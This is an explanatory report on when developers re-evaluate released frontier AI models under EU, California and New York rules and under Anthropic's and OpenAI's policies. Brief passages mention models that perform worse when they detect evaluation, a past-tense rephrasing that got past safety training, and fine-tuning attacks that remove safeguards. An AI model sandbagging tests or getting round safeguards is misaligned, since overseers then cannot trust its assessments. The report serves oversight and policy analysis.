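# When to re-evaluate a released frontier AI model

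## What is tested before release and what can change afterwards

A frontier AI model is a general-purpose model at or near the highest capability available at the time, such as Anthropic's Claude, OpenAI's GPT and Google's Gemini models. A single general-purpose model can write software, summarise contracts, answer chemistry questions and operate a web browser, whereas earlier AI systems did one job each. Before release, the developer tests the model for abilities that could help someone do serious harm, and uses the results to decide whether to release it, to whom and with what protections. The model then stays in service, often for many months. During that time the developer may train it further, connect it to new tools or rewrite the software around it, while users and outside researchers discover things that the tests missed. Re-evaluation means testing the model again because the earlier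 results may no longer hold.

A full assessment consists of risk analysis, dangerous-capability testing, safeguard testing and a decision on whether the risk is acceptable. The developer reports the outcome in a system card. These have grown long, and Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5 has more than 300 pages. Developers cannot repeat the full assessment after every change, but even a small change to the product can invalidate one of the system card's conclusions. They therefore need a way to tell which events call for new tests, and how many.

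### Dangerous capabilities, thresholds and safeguards

An evaluation systematically assesses what a model can do, how it tends to behave, or how easily someone can get around its protections. Dangerous-capability evaluations test for a short list of abilities. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) names knowledge useful for cyberattacks and for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, along with manipulation, deception, AI research and development, and the ability to act without supervision. Developers may test a model for the same danger in several ways. For example, Anthropic ran trials on how much Claude 3.7 Sonnet helped novices, measured how far it could automate acquiring a pathogen, and scored it on a public biology benchmark. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, describes these tests in *Common Elements of Frontier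 AI Safety Policies* (2025), its comparison of company policies.

Testers have to work to bring out a model's abilities, a process called elicitation. A model trained to refuse questions about pathogens may score badly on a pathogen test even if it knows the answers, so some testers use a "helpful-only" version without the refusals. Some also give the model tools during the test.

A capability threshold is the level of dangerous ability at which a developer's policy or the law requires stronger safeguards. Nine of the twelve company policies in METR's comparison contain such thresholds, and the policies most often cover biological weapons, cyberattacks and automated AI research. OpenAI has two levels for each danger, High and Critical. A model is High in biology if it can give a novice with basic technical training meaningful help in making a known biological or chemical threat. A model is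 Critical in cyberattacks if it can either find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems with no human help, or devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a hardened target when given only a high-level goal. GPT-6 Astra was the company's first model to reach that level, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026).

Safeguards are measures that limit harm from a model. Developers can train the model itself to refuse harmful requests. They can also monitor use, limit who gets access, and add classifiers, which are separate programs that scan requests and answers for dangerous content. All twelve companies promise measures of this sort, and eleven also promise to protect the model's weights, the learned numbers that make up the model, against theft.

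A developer chooses a model's safeguards based on the abilities it has measured. OpenAI will not deploy a High model until it has sufficiently reduced the associated risks, and it requires safeguards for a Critical model even during development. An evaluation that underestimates a model's abilities therefore leaves the model with weaker safeguards than it needs. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, current tests cannot rule out that a model has a given harmful ability. In *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review with contributions from more than 100 experts, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) report that several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because testing could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. They also report that models now more often distinguish a test from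 real use, and that in experiments some models have performed worse under evaluation than in other settings.

### A result belongs to one configuration

Bengio and colleagues define capabilities as the tasks a system can perform, and how well, "in specific conditions". For a released model, those conditions make up the evaluated configuration, which has six parts: the weights; the system prompt, which is the standing instructions that precede the user's conversation; the tools, such as a browser or a terminal; the inference compute, which is the computation used while the model answers; the safeguards in force; and the users with access.

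Anthropic's release of June 2026 shows how much can depend on the last two. Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5 have the same weights. Mythos 5 went to a small number of vetted partners with certain safeguards lifted, while Fable 5 went to the general public with classifiers against misuse in cybersecurity and biology. On tests of skills such as writing working attacks on software, Mythos 5 scored far higher than an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. Fable 5 performed about as well as Opus 4.8, because its classifiers detected the cyber tasks and the system passed them to that older model. Because hacking results depend on which of the two is tested, Anthropic notes for each test which one it evaluated.

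A system prompt has a smaller but measurable effect. When Anthropic tested Claude Opus 5, the model handled harmful requests better on the claude.ai website, where the system prompt contains safety instructions, than with no system prompt through the API (application programming interface), which other companies' software uses to call the model. OpenAI runs its main tests of responses to harmful requests without system-level safeguards, to check that the underlying model is good enough by itself. That is sensible, but the scores describe the model alone, not ChatGPT. Bengio and colleagues distinguish GPT-5, a model, from ChatGPT, a system that combines several models with a chat interface, content processing and web access.

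*When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose* (Reynolds, 2026) gives the general rule that a test result applies only to the object, population of cases, conditions, outcome and period covered by the test. Extending it to a later build, or to a finished application that contains the model, requires further evidence, even if the product name has not changed. Reynolds gives the example of legal-research software, where a property of one component did not carry over to the whole product. Vendors advertised products as free of invented citations because the products drew on authoritative databases, but researchers who tested the products found invented material on more than 17% of queries for two major tools.

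Reynolds was writing about benchmark scores and professional work, but the rule applies equally well to dangerous-capability tests. A material change reopens only the parts of the argument it affects. A developer who has recorded all six parts of the configuration can see which conclusions a change affects and retest only those, rather than having to retest everything or guess.

### Where a released model changes

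Abraham and Bucknall (2026), in *Silent Updates*, sort the changes after release into three layers.

The model layer consists of the weights, which post-training (further training after the long initial run) changes directly. Distillation trains a "student" model on the outputs of a stronger "teacher", which can produce a cheaper model with much of the same ability. Quantization stores the weights at lower numerical precision to save memory and computing time, but it can also change the model's answers. Hosting companies do not always disclose the precision they use. Together AI states it for the open model gpt-oss-120b, but Groq, which serves the same weights, does not.

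The system layer surrounds the model's weights. It includes system prompts, classifiers, tool access, inference budgets, retrieval (fetching documents for the model to read) and routing (choosing which of several models answers a request). Developers can change this layer quickly. Two days after releasing Fable 5, Anthropic revised the system card to record new behaviour in the safeguard against using the model to build rival frontier models. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on September 3, 2026, and by September 29 had added a system card appendix on "dots", always-on agents that run on the same model. A capability test of a model that answers one request at a time may leave much unknown about an agent that runs continuously.

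The surface layer is where people use the system, and it often differs between the chatbot and the API. When Fable 5's new classifiers detect a forbidden topic in Anthropic's own apps, the app automatically sends the request to an Opus model and shows the user a notice. The API has no automatic fallback by default. The surface layer can also differ between sellers of the same model. Microsoft's Azure service applies content filters to OpenAI models by default, and OpenAI's own API does not have those filters.

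Abraham and Bucknall observe that governance rules apply mainly to the model layer, although many changes happen in the system layer. A rule that applies only when the weights change will miss a new tool, a weaker classifier or a tenfold increase in thinking time.

A model's name does not always identify a fixed version. A snapshot identifier always refers to the same version, while an alias is a name whose underlying version the provider can change. The Chinese developer DeepSeek kept the alias "deepseek-chat" for nineteen months while the model behind it went through ten documented releases. Google tells customers that its auto-updated alias for a Gemini model always points to the latest stable version. Aliases are convenient, and a provider that documents them conceals nothing, but a customer who tested an alias in spring may be using a different model by autumn. None of the nine providers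 in Abraham and Bucknall's sample lets outsiders confirm that the model they receive is the one in the safety report.

Pinning a snapshot helps only partly, because the prompts, classifiers and routing around it can still change. Even a complete list of releases may miss some changes in performance. *Reliability of AI Agents* (2026), a study of one AI agent in commercial use, found that the agent's performance also changed at times when no release was recorded. In its own comparisons, OpenAI similarly cautions that a model's launch scores describe the version of that date, and that later scores under the same name may come from a later version.

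### Three reasons to reopen an assessment

*Deployment corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023) identifies two kinds of risk after release, those that the original assessment missed and those that arise when someone improves a model already in use. The division is sound, but the second category is too broad for deciding what to retest, because it includes both the developer's own updates and new techniques that outsiders invent. The paper's main scenario fits neither of these neatly. A company raises the number of requests that customers may send per hour, without changing the model. Programs that run the model in a loop, which used to stall a few minutes into each hour, become usable, and someone soon uses them in a campaign to destabilise a small country.

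It is more useful to ask whether the system, access to it or its use has changed, or only what is known about it. A hypothetical example shows why this distinction matters.

Suppose a developer releases a coding model in January. In testing, the model could read and write code but not run it. It found flaws in small programs but couldn't turn any into a working attack, so the developer placed it below its cyber threshold and sold it to 200 companies whose identities it had checked. In March the developer adds a tool that lets the model run code and read the error messages, and on the same day opens the service to anyone with an email address. In May a university group reports giving the January version, without the new tool, fifty attempts at each task and keeping the best one. The model produced working attacks on a third of the tasks it had failed before release.

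Adding the tool changes the system. The January score is still accurate for a model that cannot run code, but customers no longer use that model. With the tool, the model can try an attack, see why it failed and try again, and the January tests did not measure how much this helps. The remedy is to repeat the cyber tests with the tool attached.

Opening the service to the public is a change of access. It does not make the model more capable, so the January score is still valid, but the decision based on that score no longer holds. The developer accepted a certain level of ability when the users were 200 known companies, and now has to ask whether the same level is acceptable when anyone can use the model, including people who will try to misuse it. This calls for a new risk analysis and harder testing of the safeguards, but possibly no new capability test.

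The university's letter changes only what the developer knows. Yet it damages the January result more than the other events do, because it shows that the score was too low for the configuration the developer tested. It also casts doubt on other conclusions drawn from the same test method, including those about the company's other models. Discoveries of this kind are common with safeguards. Bengio and colleagues cite research in which rephrasing a harmful request in the past tense was enough to get past a model's safety training, and *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* cites a competition that produced more than 60,000 successful attacks on the safeguards of 19 AI systems in commercial use.

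The developer did not change the weights during any of this, so a policy that required new tests only after retraining would have required none from January to May.

After each such event, the developer has to notice the change, judge whether it matters, choose how much to retest, act on the result, and publish. The developer is unlikely to overlook its own tool, but the letter from the university has no effect unless someone reads it and passes it on. To judge whether a change matters, the developer needs to compare the updated model with the baseline version, the last one that went through a full assessment. Comparing each update only with the one before it can miss gains in ability that are small in each round of training but add up over several. To decide how much to retest, the developer can start with a light-touch evaluation, a cheaper and usually automated set of tests that shows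 whether a full assessment is necessary. It can also commit in advance to triggers, which are events, dates or measurements that oblige it to reassess. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI lists such triggers. Depending on the result, the developer may add a classifier, withdraw the tool or return to an older snapshot. The published account has to name the configuration that the developer tested, so that anyone relying on the result knows what it applies to.

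## What the law requires when a released model changes

Three laws impose duties on frontier developers who change a model after release: the European Union's AI Act, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act. The European rules go furthest because they specify when to reassess a model, whereas the two American laws mainly concern what developers publish.

The AI Act's strictest rules for general-purpose models apply to those with "systemic risk". The act presumes that a model has such risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations. Developers of these models must evaluate them, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and maintain adequate cybersecurity. Independent experts drafted a code of practice that gives the details, and the European Commission, the EU's executive, published it in July 2025. The Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* is an online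 copy of the part that covers these models.

Companies sign the code voluntarily. Those that sign can show that they comply with the act by following the code, while others have to explain their own methods to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that enforces these rules. According to the Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), companies that haven't signed may also receive more requests for information, including about changes to their models.

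### Light-touch evaluations and full assessments

Measure 1.2 of the code requires two levels of testing. The lower level is light-touch evaluations, which the developer runs throughout the model's life at trigger points it chooses. The code suggests defining the trigger points by time, training compute, stage of development, user access, inference compute or "affordances", meaning the tools, computing power and other means available to the model. A developer might run an automated set of tests every month, and again whenever it connects the model to a new tool or doubles the time the model may spend reasoning. The code sets no minimum frequency, but the developer must describe and justify its trigger points in its safety framework, a policy document that it gives to the AI Office.

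The upper level is the full assessment. If the developer finds the risks unacceptable, it has to add safeguards and repeat the assessment. The tests have to meet much higher standards at this level. Testers must be at least as good at elicitation as the people who might misuse the model, and must use the kinds of tools and scaffolds that the developer expects in real use. Under the code, at least 20 business days of testing is appropriate for most risks and test methods, and outside evaluators are normally required.

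A developer must complete a full assessment before putting the model on the EU market. Under the conditions in Measure 7.6, it must do another if the case for the model's safety seriously weakens or, for its most capable models, once six months have passed. The developer can keep any parts of the earlier assessment that still hold. Light-touch evaluations, monitoring of the model in use and serious incidents can give the developer reason to investigate further, or to carry out a full assessment, at any other time.

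### When the case for release no longer holds

By the time a model goes on the market, the developer has to give the AI Office a Model Report. This explains why the risks are acceptable and lists the foreseeable conditions under which that explanation would fail. Under Measure 7.6, the developer must update the report if it has reasonable grounds to believe that something has "materially undermined" the explanation. The code gives five examples:

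- One of the conditions listed in the report has occurred.
- The model's capabilities, tendencies or affordances have changed or will change materially, for instance through further post-training, new tools or more inference compute.
- The model's use, or the way that companies build it into other systems, has changed or will change materially.
- A serious incident or near miss has involved this model or a similar one.
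- New developments suggest that the assessment was materially inaccurate, for instance because test methods have greatly improved.

These grounds cover much more than retraining. For the hypothetical coding model described earlier, the new code-running tool falls under the second example, the opening to the public under the third, and the university's finding under the fifth, but the deadlines differ.

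| Event | What the developer must do | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| It deliberately changes the model in a way that undermines the case for release | Full assessment and updated Model Report | Before the change reaches the market |
| It learns of another ground, such as an incident or an outside finding | Full assessment and updated Model Report | Within a "reasonable amount of time" |
| Six months pass since the last report on one of its most capable models | Full assessment and updated Model Report, unless exempt | At the six-month mark |
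| It approves an updated report internally | Give the AI Office access | Within five business days |

The developer can submit a report up to 15 business days late if it supplies an interim version without delay and the AI Office considers that the developer is acting in good faith.

The developer of the coding model would have had to finish its new assessment before releasing the tool, but would have had a reasonable time to respond to the university. The rule is less clear about opening the service to the public. A developer could argue that selling the same model to more people is not a "deliberate change to a model" and so needs no assessment in advance. A careful developer would still assess first, because otherwise the public could be using the model while the developer was still working out whether its safeguards were strong enough.

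The code does not define "materially", but it requires the developer to leave a safety margin in its original decision, to allow for later gains in capability and for tests that failed to bring out everything the model could do. Suppose a developer treats a score of 50% on a cyber test as its threshold, and a new tool adds ten points. A model that scored 20% without the tool is still well below the threshold, so the case for releasing it probably stands. A model that scored 45% now exceeds the threshold. Whether the tool is a material change depends on how close the model already was to the threshold, so developers can't decide this with a list of approved tools.

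### The six-month rule and "similarly safe or safer" models

The six-month rule applies to models that are among the developer's most capable on the market. It can cover changes that the list of events leaves out, such as a series of small updates that each seemed immaterial. A developer doesn't have to send a new report if the model's capabilities, tendencies and affordances have not changed since the last one, if the developer will release a more capable model in less than a month, or if the model counts as "similarly safe or safer" for every systemic risk the developer has identified.

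Appendix 2 defines "similarly safe or safer" by comparison with a safe reference model. To serve as a reference, a model must either have completed a full assessment, with acceptable risks and a report to the AI Office, or have been on the market before the code's publication. The developer also needs detailed knowledge of the reference model, which the code assumes for a company's own models, and must have no other reason to think its risks unacceptable. The model under comparison then has to meet three conditions:

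1. The developer foresees no materially different way in which this model could cause the harm in question.
2. On light-weight benchmarks of general ability and of abilities specific to the risk, the model scores no higher than the reference, within a negligible margin of error. The developer may disregard minor gains that do not materially increase the risk.
3. The developer knows of no difference in capabilities, tendencies or safeguards that could foreseeably lead to a material increase in risk, and has no other reason to believe that the risk is materially higher.

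For example, a developer might distil a small model from a large one that it has fully assessed. If the small model scores lower on every relevant benchmark and has the same safeguards, it will probably qualify. But if the developer removes a classifier that blocked requests about pathogens, the small model may not meet the third condition, despite its lower scores.

A model that qualifies also needs no outside evaluators for that risk and no published summary of its Model Report. These are large exemptions, so the choice of reference model matters. The code appears to prevent a developer from justifying each version by comparing it with the one before, because a reference model released since the code's publication must itself have completed a full assessment. The reference model therefore serves as a baseline version. Models released before July 2025 are weaker references, since they need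 not have gone through the code's process, but today's frontier models are too capable to qualify by comparison with them.

A reference can also lose its status, for instance when someone discovers a dangerous ability in it. The developer then has six months to find another reference or to complete the parts of the assessment it skipped. Six months is a long time to keep a model in service after losing the main evidence for its safety.

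While the code was being drafted, industry objected to fixed reporting intervals. It argued that reports due every six months were not risk-based and would divert safety engineers and researchers to writing redundant documents. It wanted developers to report instead when a model's risk profile had changed substantially. The objection concerned reviews of whether a company's safety framework was adequate and whether the company was following it, but it applies equally to Model Reports.

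The main evidence of the drafters' answer is the final text. They required framework reviews every 12 months, kept the six-month period for Model Reports, and stated in the code's principles that developers "need not duplicate assessments that are still appropriate". The three exemptions serve the same purpose. In a statement that the Future of Life Institute reproduces with the chapter, the chairs add that they wrote the chapter assuming only about 5 to 15 companies would face these duties.

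The objection is reasonable for a model that has not changed, but the final rule largely exempts such models. A fixed date is useful for a model that has changed, because a rule based only on events relies on the developer to notice each event and judge it material, even though it has commercial reasons to judge otherwise. The first exemption partly restores this reliance on the developer's judgment, because a developer that believes nothing has changed can skip the report, and the code does not specify how it should check. A light-touch evaluation just before the six-month date would take little effort and would provide such a check.

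### When another company modifies the model

The original developer remains responsible for its own updates. The Commission's guidelines treat everything the developer does to a model after the large pre-training run, before or after release, as part of the same model's life. *Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models* (2025), by the law firm Orrick, points out that further training by the original developer never creates a new model in this sense. Renaming an update therefore does not remove the developer's existing duties.

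The position is different when another company modifies the model. That company takes on a developer's legal duties only if its modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. As an indicative test, the Commission uses computing power: the modification must have taken more than a third of the operations that went into training the original. For a model trained with 5 × 10²⁵ operations, the threshold is

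5 × 10²⁵ ÷ 3 ≈ 1.7 × 10²⁵ operations.

A company that used 1.2 × 10²⁵ operations to modify this model would stay below the threshold, although the act would presume systemic risk in a model trained from scratch with the same amount. The threshold is also inexact, because the Commission accepts estimates of training compute with an error of up to 30%. The true figure for the original model could be between 3.5 and 6.5 × 10²⁵, which would put the threshold, a third of that figure, between about 1.2 and 2.2 × 10²⁵.

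If a company modifies a model with systemic risk and cannot find out or estimate how much computing power the original took, the threshold is a third of 10²⁵, or about 3.3 × 10²⁴. In this example, that is a fifth of the normal threshold. A company that crosses the threshold on such a model must notify the Commission and meet the duties for systemic-risk models, though its documentation need only cover the modification.

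The Commission gives two main reasons for this approach. Training on a fixed amount of data takes more computing power for a larger model, so a relative threshold treats large and small models alike. A modification on this scale could also change the risk in ways the original developer could not reasonably foresee. The Commission acknowledges that few modifications may currently qualify, and its *General FAQ* adds that most fine-tuning will fall below the threshold.

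Training compute, however, is a poor measure of how much a change matters. A new system prompt, a web browser or a longer reasoning budget uses no training compute, so these changes can never reach the threshold, no matter how much they add to what the model can do. Small fine-tuning runs use very little. By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six operations per parameter (one of the model's weights) for each token (a word or piece of a word). Fine-tuning a model with 500 billion parameters on 10 million tokens would therefore take about 3 × 10¹⁹ operations, less than one part in 500,000 of the threshold in the example. A company would need more than 5 trillion tokens to cross it. Yet the code requires developers to build safeguards that can withstand "fine-tuning attacks", in which someone removes the protections through further training.

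The one-third threshold is a reasonable way to decide when a customer should take on a developer's legal duties, but it would be a bad trigger for retesting. Smaller modifications can matter to the original developer, because Measure 7.6 covers material changes in how others use its model or build it into their systems. The original developer may count as the modifier when customers fine-tune through its API, since the Commission looks at who controls the weights.

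### Enforcement since August 2026

The duties for general-purpose models have applied since August 2, 2025, but the European Commission could not enforce them until a year later. It can now demand information, evaluate a model itself, require safeguards, and restrict or recall a model. It can also impose fines of up to 3% of global annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission still describes technical discussions with developers as its "first tool of choice" in *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*. It keeps the formal powers for cases where discussion is not enough.

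The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on August 24, 2026. Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, reports that developers of systemic-risk models received additional questions about their specific duties. By late November the Commission had also asked OpenAI and Anthropic about recent safety incidents. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, reports that it asked how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had changed their risk assessments and safety practices in response. With the last question, the Commission came close to asking whether the incidents had led to a re-evaluation.

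Uuk also describes an open letter in which civil-society groups, researchers and two members of the European Parliament urge EU leaders to enforce the rules fully. The signatories point out that the most demanding duties depend on what companies declare about themselves, and they want the EU to be able to verify claims about compute use and test results. Their concern applies to Measure 7.6, under which the developer first decides whether a change is material.

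High-risk AI systems are a separate category with their own rule on changes planned in advance. A 2026 amendment, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, moved the deadline for most of them to December 2, 2027, but it did not move the enforcement date for general-purpose models (Mills, 2026, *EU AI Act Gives Deployers 16-Month Compliance Reprieve*). Under a transitional rule, general-purpose models that were on the market before August 2, 2025 have until August 2, 2027 to comply, and the Commission applies this rule to a model's entire life. Because a developer's later versions count as the same model, a recent update built on an old pre-training run may also have until August 2027.

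### California and New York

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), known as SB 53, covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. The total includes operations the developer uses for later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modifications, so a model can come under the law after its release. For example, a model trained with 9 × 10²⁵ operations would cross the threshold if the developer then used another 2 × 10²⁵ for reinforcement learning.

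A developer must publish a transparency report before or when it deploys a new frontier model or a "substantially modified version" of an existing one. If the developer and its affiliates had revenues above $500 million in the previous year, the report must also summarise its assessments of catastrophic risk, their results and the involvement of outside evaluators. A system card containing this information is enough.

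SB 53 does not define "substantially modified". Each large developer must describe in its published safety framework how it decides whether a modification is substantial enough to require a report. The law also requires developers to follow their frameworks, so each developer's definition is binding on it. The drawback is that a narrow definition leads to fewer reports. For example, a developer that counts only further training could add tools or lengthen reasoning time without publishing a new report. It would still have to state that definition publicly and publish any material change to the framework, with its reasons, within 30 days.

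The duty is also narrower than the one in the EU code. A large developer that substantially modifies a model must publish summaries of the assessments it carried out under its framework. SB 53 itself does not prescribe which tests to repeat, so a developer whose framework requires little retesting will have little to summarize.

New York's law now closely resembles California's. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the original Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025 and a heavily amended version on March 27, 2026, as Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) reports. The amended law takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* (2026).

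The amending bill, the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, requires a report for each "substantially modified version". Like SB 53, it leaves developers to explain how they apply the phrase, but it calls for them to do so "in detail". A large developer that fails to publish a required report or comply with its own framework faces a penalty of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will administer the law.

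Both laws apply to companies that train frontier models. Companies that only use, host or build applications on other developers' models are not frontier developers under the New York law, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) explains. A start-up that connected someone else's model to laboratory equipment would therefore not have to publish a transparency report, even if the connection made the model far more dangerous.

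No comparable federal law existed when New York amended its act, and Cooley describes the two states as creating a state-led approach in its absence. If equivalent federal requirements for reporting incidents are adopted, New York's new office may let developers meet those instead of the state's own, but this option does not cover the reports on modified models.

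## What developers have promised to do

The laws largely leave developers to decide when a change is material or substantial, so developers' own policies matter a great deal. Anthropic and OpenAI both issued new ones in 2026. Anthropic has moved from numerical triggers towards regular reports and its own judgement. OpenAI has added a document that follows the EU code, though its wording is looser in places.

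### Anthropic's old numerical triggers

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) applied from May 2025 until February 2026. Under it, the company ran what amounted to a light-touch evaluation on new and existing models "as needed". The aim was to find out whether a model was "notably more capable" than the last one to go through a full assessment. A model met that description if either of these was true:

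- It did better on automated tests in dangerous areas, by an amount equal to at least a fourfold rise in "effective compute".
- Six months' worth of fine-tuning and other improvements, such as better prompts and scaffolds, had accumulated.

If neither was true, the policy required no further testing. The Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of carrying out the policy, could still order a full assessment.

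Effective compute expresses a performance improvement as the extra training compute that would have produced it. Suppose a developer trains a new model with twice as much compute as the last one, and better methods make each operation twice as productive. The new model performs as if the developer had used four times the compute with the old methods, so it reaches the trigger. A count of training operations, like the one in California's SB 53, would show only a doubling.

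The measure describes a model immediately after pre-training, before anyone fine-tunes it or gives it tools. Anthropic couldn't precisely estimate the effect of those later improvements, so it set a six-month interval for re-evaluation instead. The interval was the same for all improvements, so a scaffold that doubled a model's success at hacking would no more have triggered an early re-evaluation than a trivial change to a prompt, unless the Responsible Scaling Officer stepped in.

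### Risk Reports

Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026. Under its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect in July, the company publishes a Risk Report every three to six months. Each report covers all models publicly available on a given date, along with some that only Anthropic's staff use. It describes what the models can do, which safeguards are in place and how much risk remains. Anthropic must also describe noteworthy changes to the safeguards since the last report, including temporary ones. If it switched off an important classifier for a few weeks, it should have to disclose that afterwards.

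Anthropic's policy requires its reports to cover every public model, which is a strength because older models stay on sale and people can still misuse them. Anthropic has to present evaluation results for each model, though it can group similar models together, and the policy doesn't require it to rerun the tests for each report.

The reports can also come months after a change. The coverage date may be up to 30 days before publication, and the next report may be published six months after the previous one. If Anthropic adds a tool the day after the coverage date, the first Risk Report to include it could appear about seven months later.

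Between reports, Anthropic promises a separate analysis when it publicly deploys a model that is "significantly more capable" than any whose risks it has already analysed publicly. It does not define the phrase. It is also unclear whether updating a model already in service counts as deploying one. The 2025 policy expressly covered existing models.

Another weakness is that the comparison point moves. Under the 2025 policy, Anthropic compared a model with the last one to undergo a full assessment, but under the 2026 policy, a model is included in the comparison once a system card contains a risk analysis of it. If Anthropic publishes a card with each release, it compares each new model only with the previous one, so small gains can accumulate without triggering an analysis.

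How much this matters depends on how thorough the system cards are. If each card contains a thorough analysis, the comparison point moves only because Anthropic has examined the new model. But if Anthropic mostly argues in each card that the new model is close to the previous one and relies on its earlier conclusions, then after a few such cards nobody will have properly examined the current model. The next Risk Report should reveal the problem, but by then the model may have been in public use for months.

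Anthropic has used a fixed comparison point before. When it launched Claude Opus 4.5, it promised to report on the risk of sabotage by each future frontier model that clearly exceeded Opus 4.5's capabilities. It published the first of these reports, for Claude Opus 4.6, in February (Anthropic, 2026). Eventually every new model will exceed a fixed reference, and the trigger will stop distinguishing between them. Anthropic could solve this by moving the reference only after a full assessment, as it did under the 2025 policy.

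The consequences of a bad result have changed too. Under the 2025 policy, Anthropic would replace a model with a less capable one if it could not provide the stronger safeguards the model needed or an adequate substitute. The 2026 policy separates Anthropic's own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry, and Anthropic says it "cannot commit to following" the recommendations "unilaterally." It argues that if careful developers paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. Anthropic still promises to maintain its current protections against misuse for chemical and biological weapons. For other risks, it may conclude in a Risk Report that a model's benefits justify keeping it in service.

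### OpenAI's grounds for a new assessment

OpenAI has two overlapping policies. Its *Preparedness Framework* contains the High and Critical thresholds. Under that framework, a group of senior staff called the Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, and the company's leadership can accept or reject the advice. In May 2026 OpenAI added its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which explains how it meets its legal duties in California and the EU. OpenAI (2026) says the *Preparedness Framework* "remains the foundation" of its approach to the most serious risks.

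The newer framework is more explicit about updates. For models subject to the EU AI Act, OpenAI promises to reassess the risks and update the Model Report if it has reasonable grounds to believe that the basis for accepting the model's risks has been "materially undermined". The framework gives three examples: further post-training that materially changes what the model can do, new uses or integrations into OpenAI's systems that materially increase risk, and a serious incident. Dots, the always-on agents that OpenAI built on GPT-6 Astra, are an integration that could qualify.

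The wording comes from the EU code, but OpenAI's examples leave out some of those in the code, including extra inference compute and new evidence that the original assessment was wrong. The general test still covers both, but an employee who used OpenAI's examples as a checklist could overlook a letter from a university reporting that the model can do more than the tests showed.

OpenAI also decides every six months whether to update the Model Report for its most capable models. It adopts the code's three exceptions but loosens the one for unchanged models by considering only whether capabilities have materially changed, not tendencies or affordances. If OpenAI connected a model to a company's email and payment systems, the model would be no more capable than before but would have more ways to do harm. This change would rule out the exception under the code, but might not under OpenAI's wording.

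The exception also conflicts with OpenAI's own view of testing. OpenAI treats a single round of elicitation as a lower bound on what a model can do, because better scaffolds and techniques may reveal more capabilities later. That is a good reason to retest models that have not changed, which are the kind this exception covers.

OpenAI's framework is weakest on light-touch evaluations. The EU code requires them throughout a model's life, but OpenAI says only that it "may from time to time" conduct them, for example when it releases an updated model or has reason to believe that a model's risks have materially changed. The published framework summarizes a fuller document that OpenAI prepares under the code. That document may be firmer, but the public can hold the company only to the summary.

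The Frontier Governance Framework is also OpenAI's published framework under California's SB 53, but it lacks the test the law requires for deciding when a modification is substantial. The closest equivalent is its list of reasons to update a Model Report, and that list applies only to models subject to the EU act.

The hypothetical coding model described earlier shows how the policies differ. Its developer added a code-running tool and opened the service to the public on the same day in March, then heard from the university in May.

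| Event | Anthropic, 2025 policy | Anthropic, 2026 policy | OpenAI, 2026 framework (EU models) |
|---|---|---|---|
| New code-running tool | Counts towards the six-month trigger | Next Risk Report, unless it counts as deploying a "significantly more capable" model | New assessment if it materially increases risk |
| Service opens to the public | No numerical trigger | Next Risk Report | New assessment if the new use materially increases risk |
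| University finds hidden ability | Taken into account at the next full assessment | Next Risk Report | New assessment if it materially undermines the case for release |
| Six months pass | Full assessment if six months' improvements have accumulated | Risk Report due by then | Decision on whether to update, with three exceptions |

OpenAI's framework works best for individual events that the company judges material, while Anthropic's 2026 policy is better for ensuring that someone re-examines every public model, even if no one has noticed a reason to.

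### When a better model is always about to arrive

OpenAI can also skip the six-monthly update if it plans to release a more capable model in less than a month. This exception makes sense if the new model replaces the old one, because the old model would be gone by the time a report on it was ready. But companies often keep selling the old model because customers have built products on it.

Suppose a company releases model A in January and plans to release the more capable model B on July 20. When A's six-month date arrives in early July, the company can skip the update because B is less than a month away. If A is no longer one of the company's most capable models once B is out, the six-monthly check stops applying to it. Customers could then use A for years without the company ever doing a scheduled review of it.

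If A still counts as one of the most capable models, OpenAI may be able to use the exception again at the next date. If the company releases a more capable model every two months, a randomly chosen date has about an even chance of falling within a month of the next release. If it releases one every month, the exception would almost always be available. The exception also depends on what OpenAI "plans" to release, and the framework has no rule for delayed releases.

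The assessment of the new model, B, provides some information about the old one, A. If B is more capable in every relevant way and its risks are acceptable, A's abilities are probably not the main concern, but A's safeguards might be. B may have new classifiers that block a recently discovered jailbreak, while A still runs the old ones. Someone who wanted to misuse the company's models would then choose A.

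The company could easily fix this by limiting the exception to models it will withdraw when it releases the new one, or by rerunning the safeguard tests on any model that stays on sale. The exception should also lapse if the company has not released the new model after a month.

### Why the companies prefer judgement

Anthropic's case against fixed numbers rests largely on its own experience. Its first policy, from 2023, required evaluations every three months. In its review of the first year, Anthropic disclosed that it had finished its most recent round three days late, and that the delay had let its teams improve elicitation and produce better evaluations. It also found that some of its tests had lacked basic techniques, such as giving the model several attempts and keeping the best. Anthropic concluded that the three-month interval made teams prioritize frequent testing over thorough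 testing, and extended the interval to six months.

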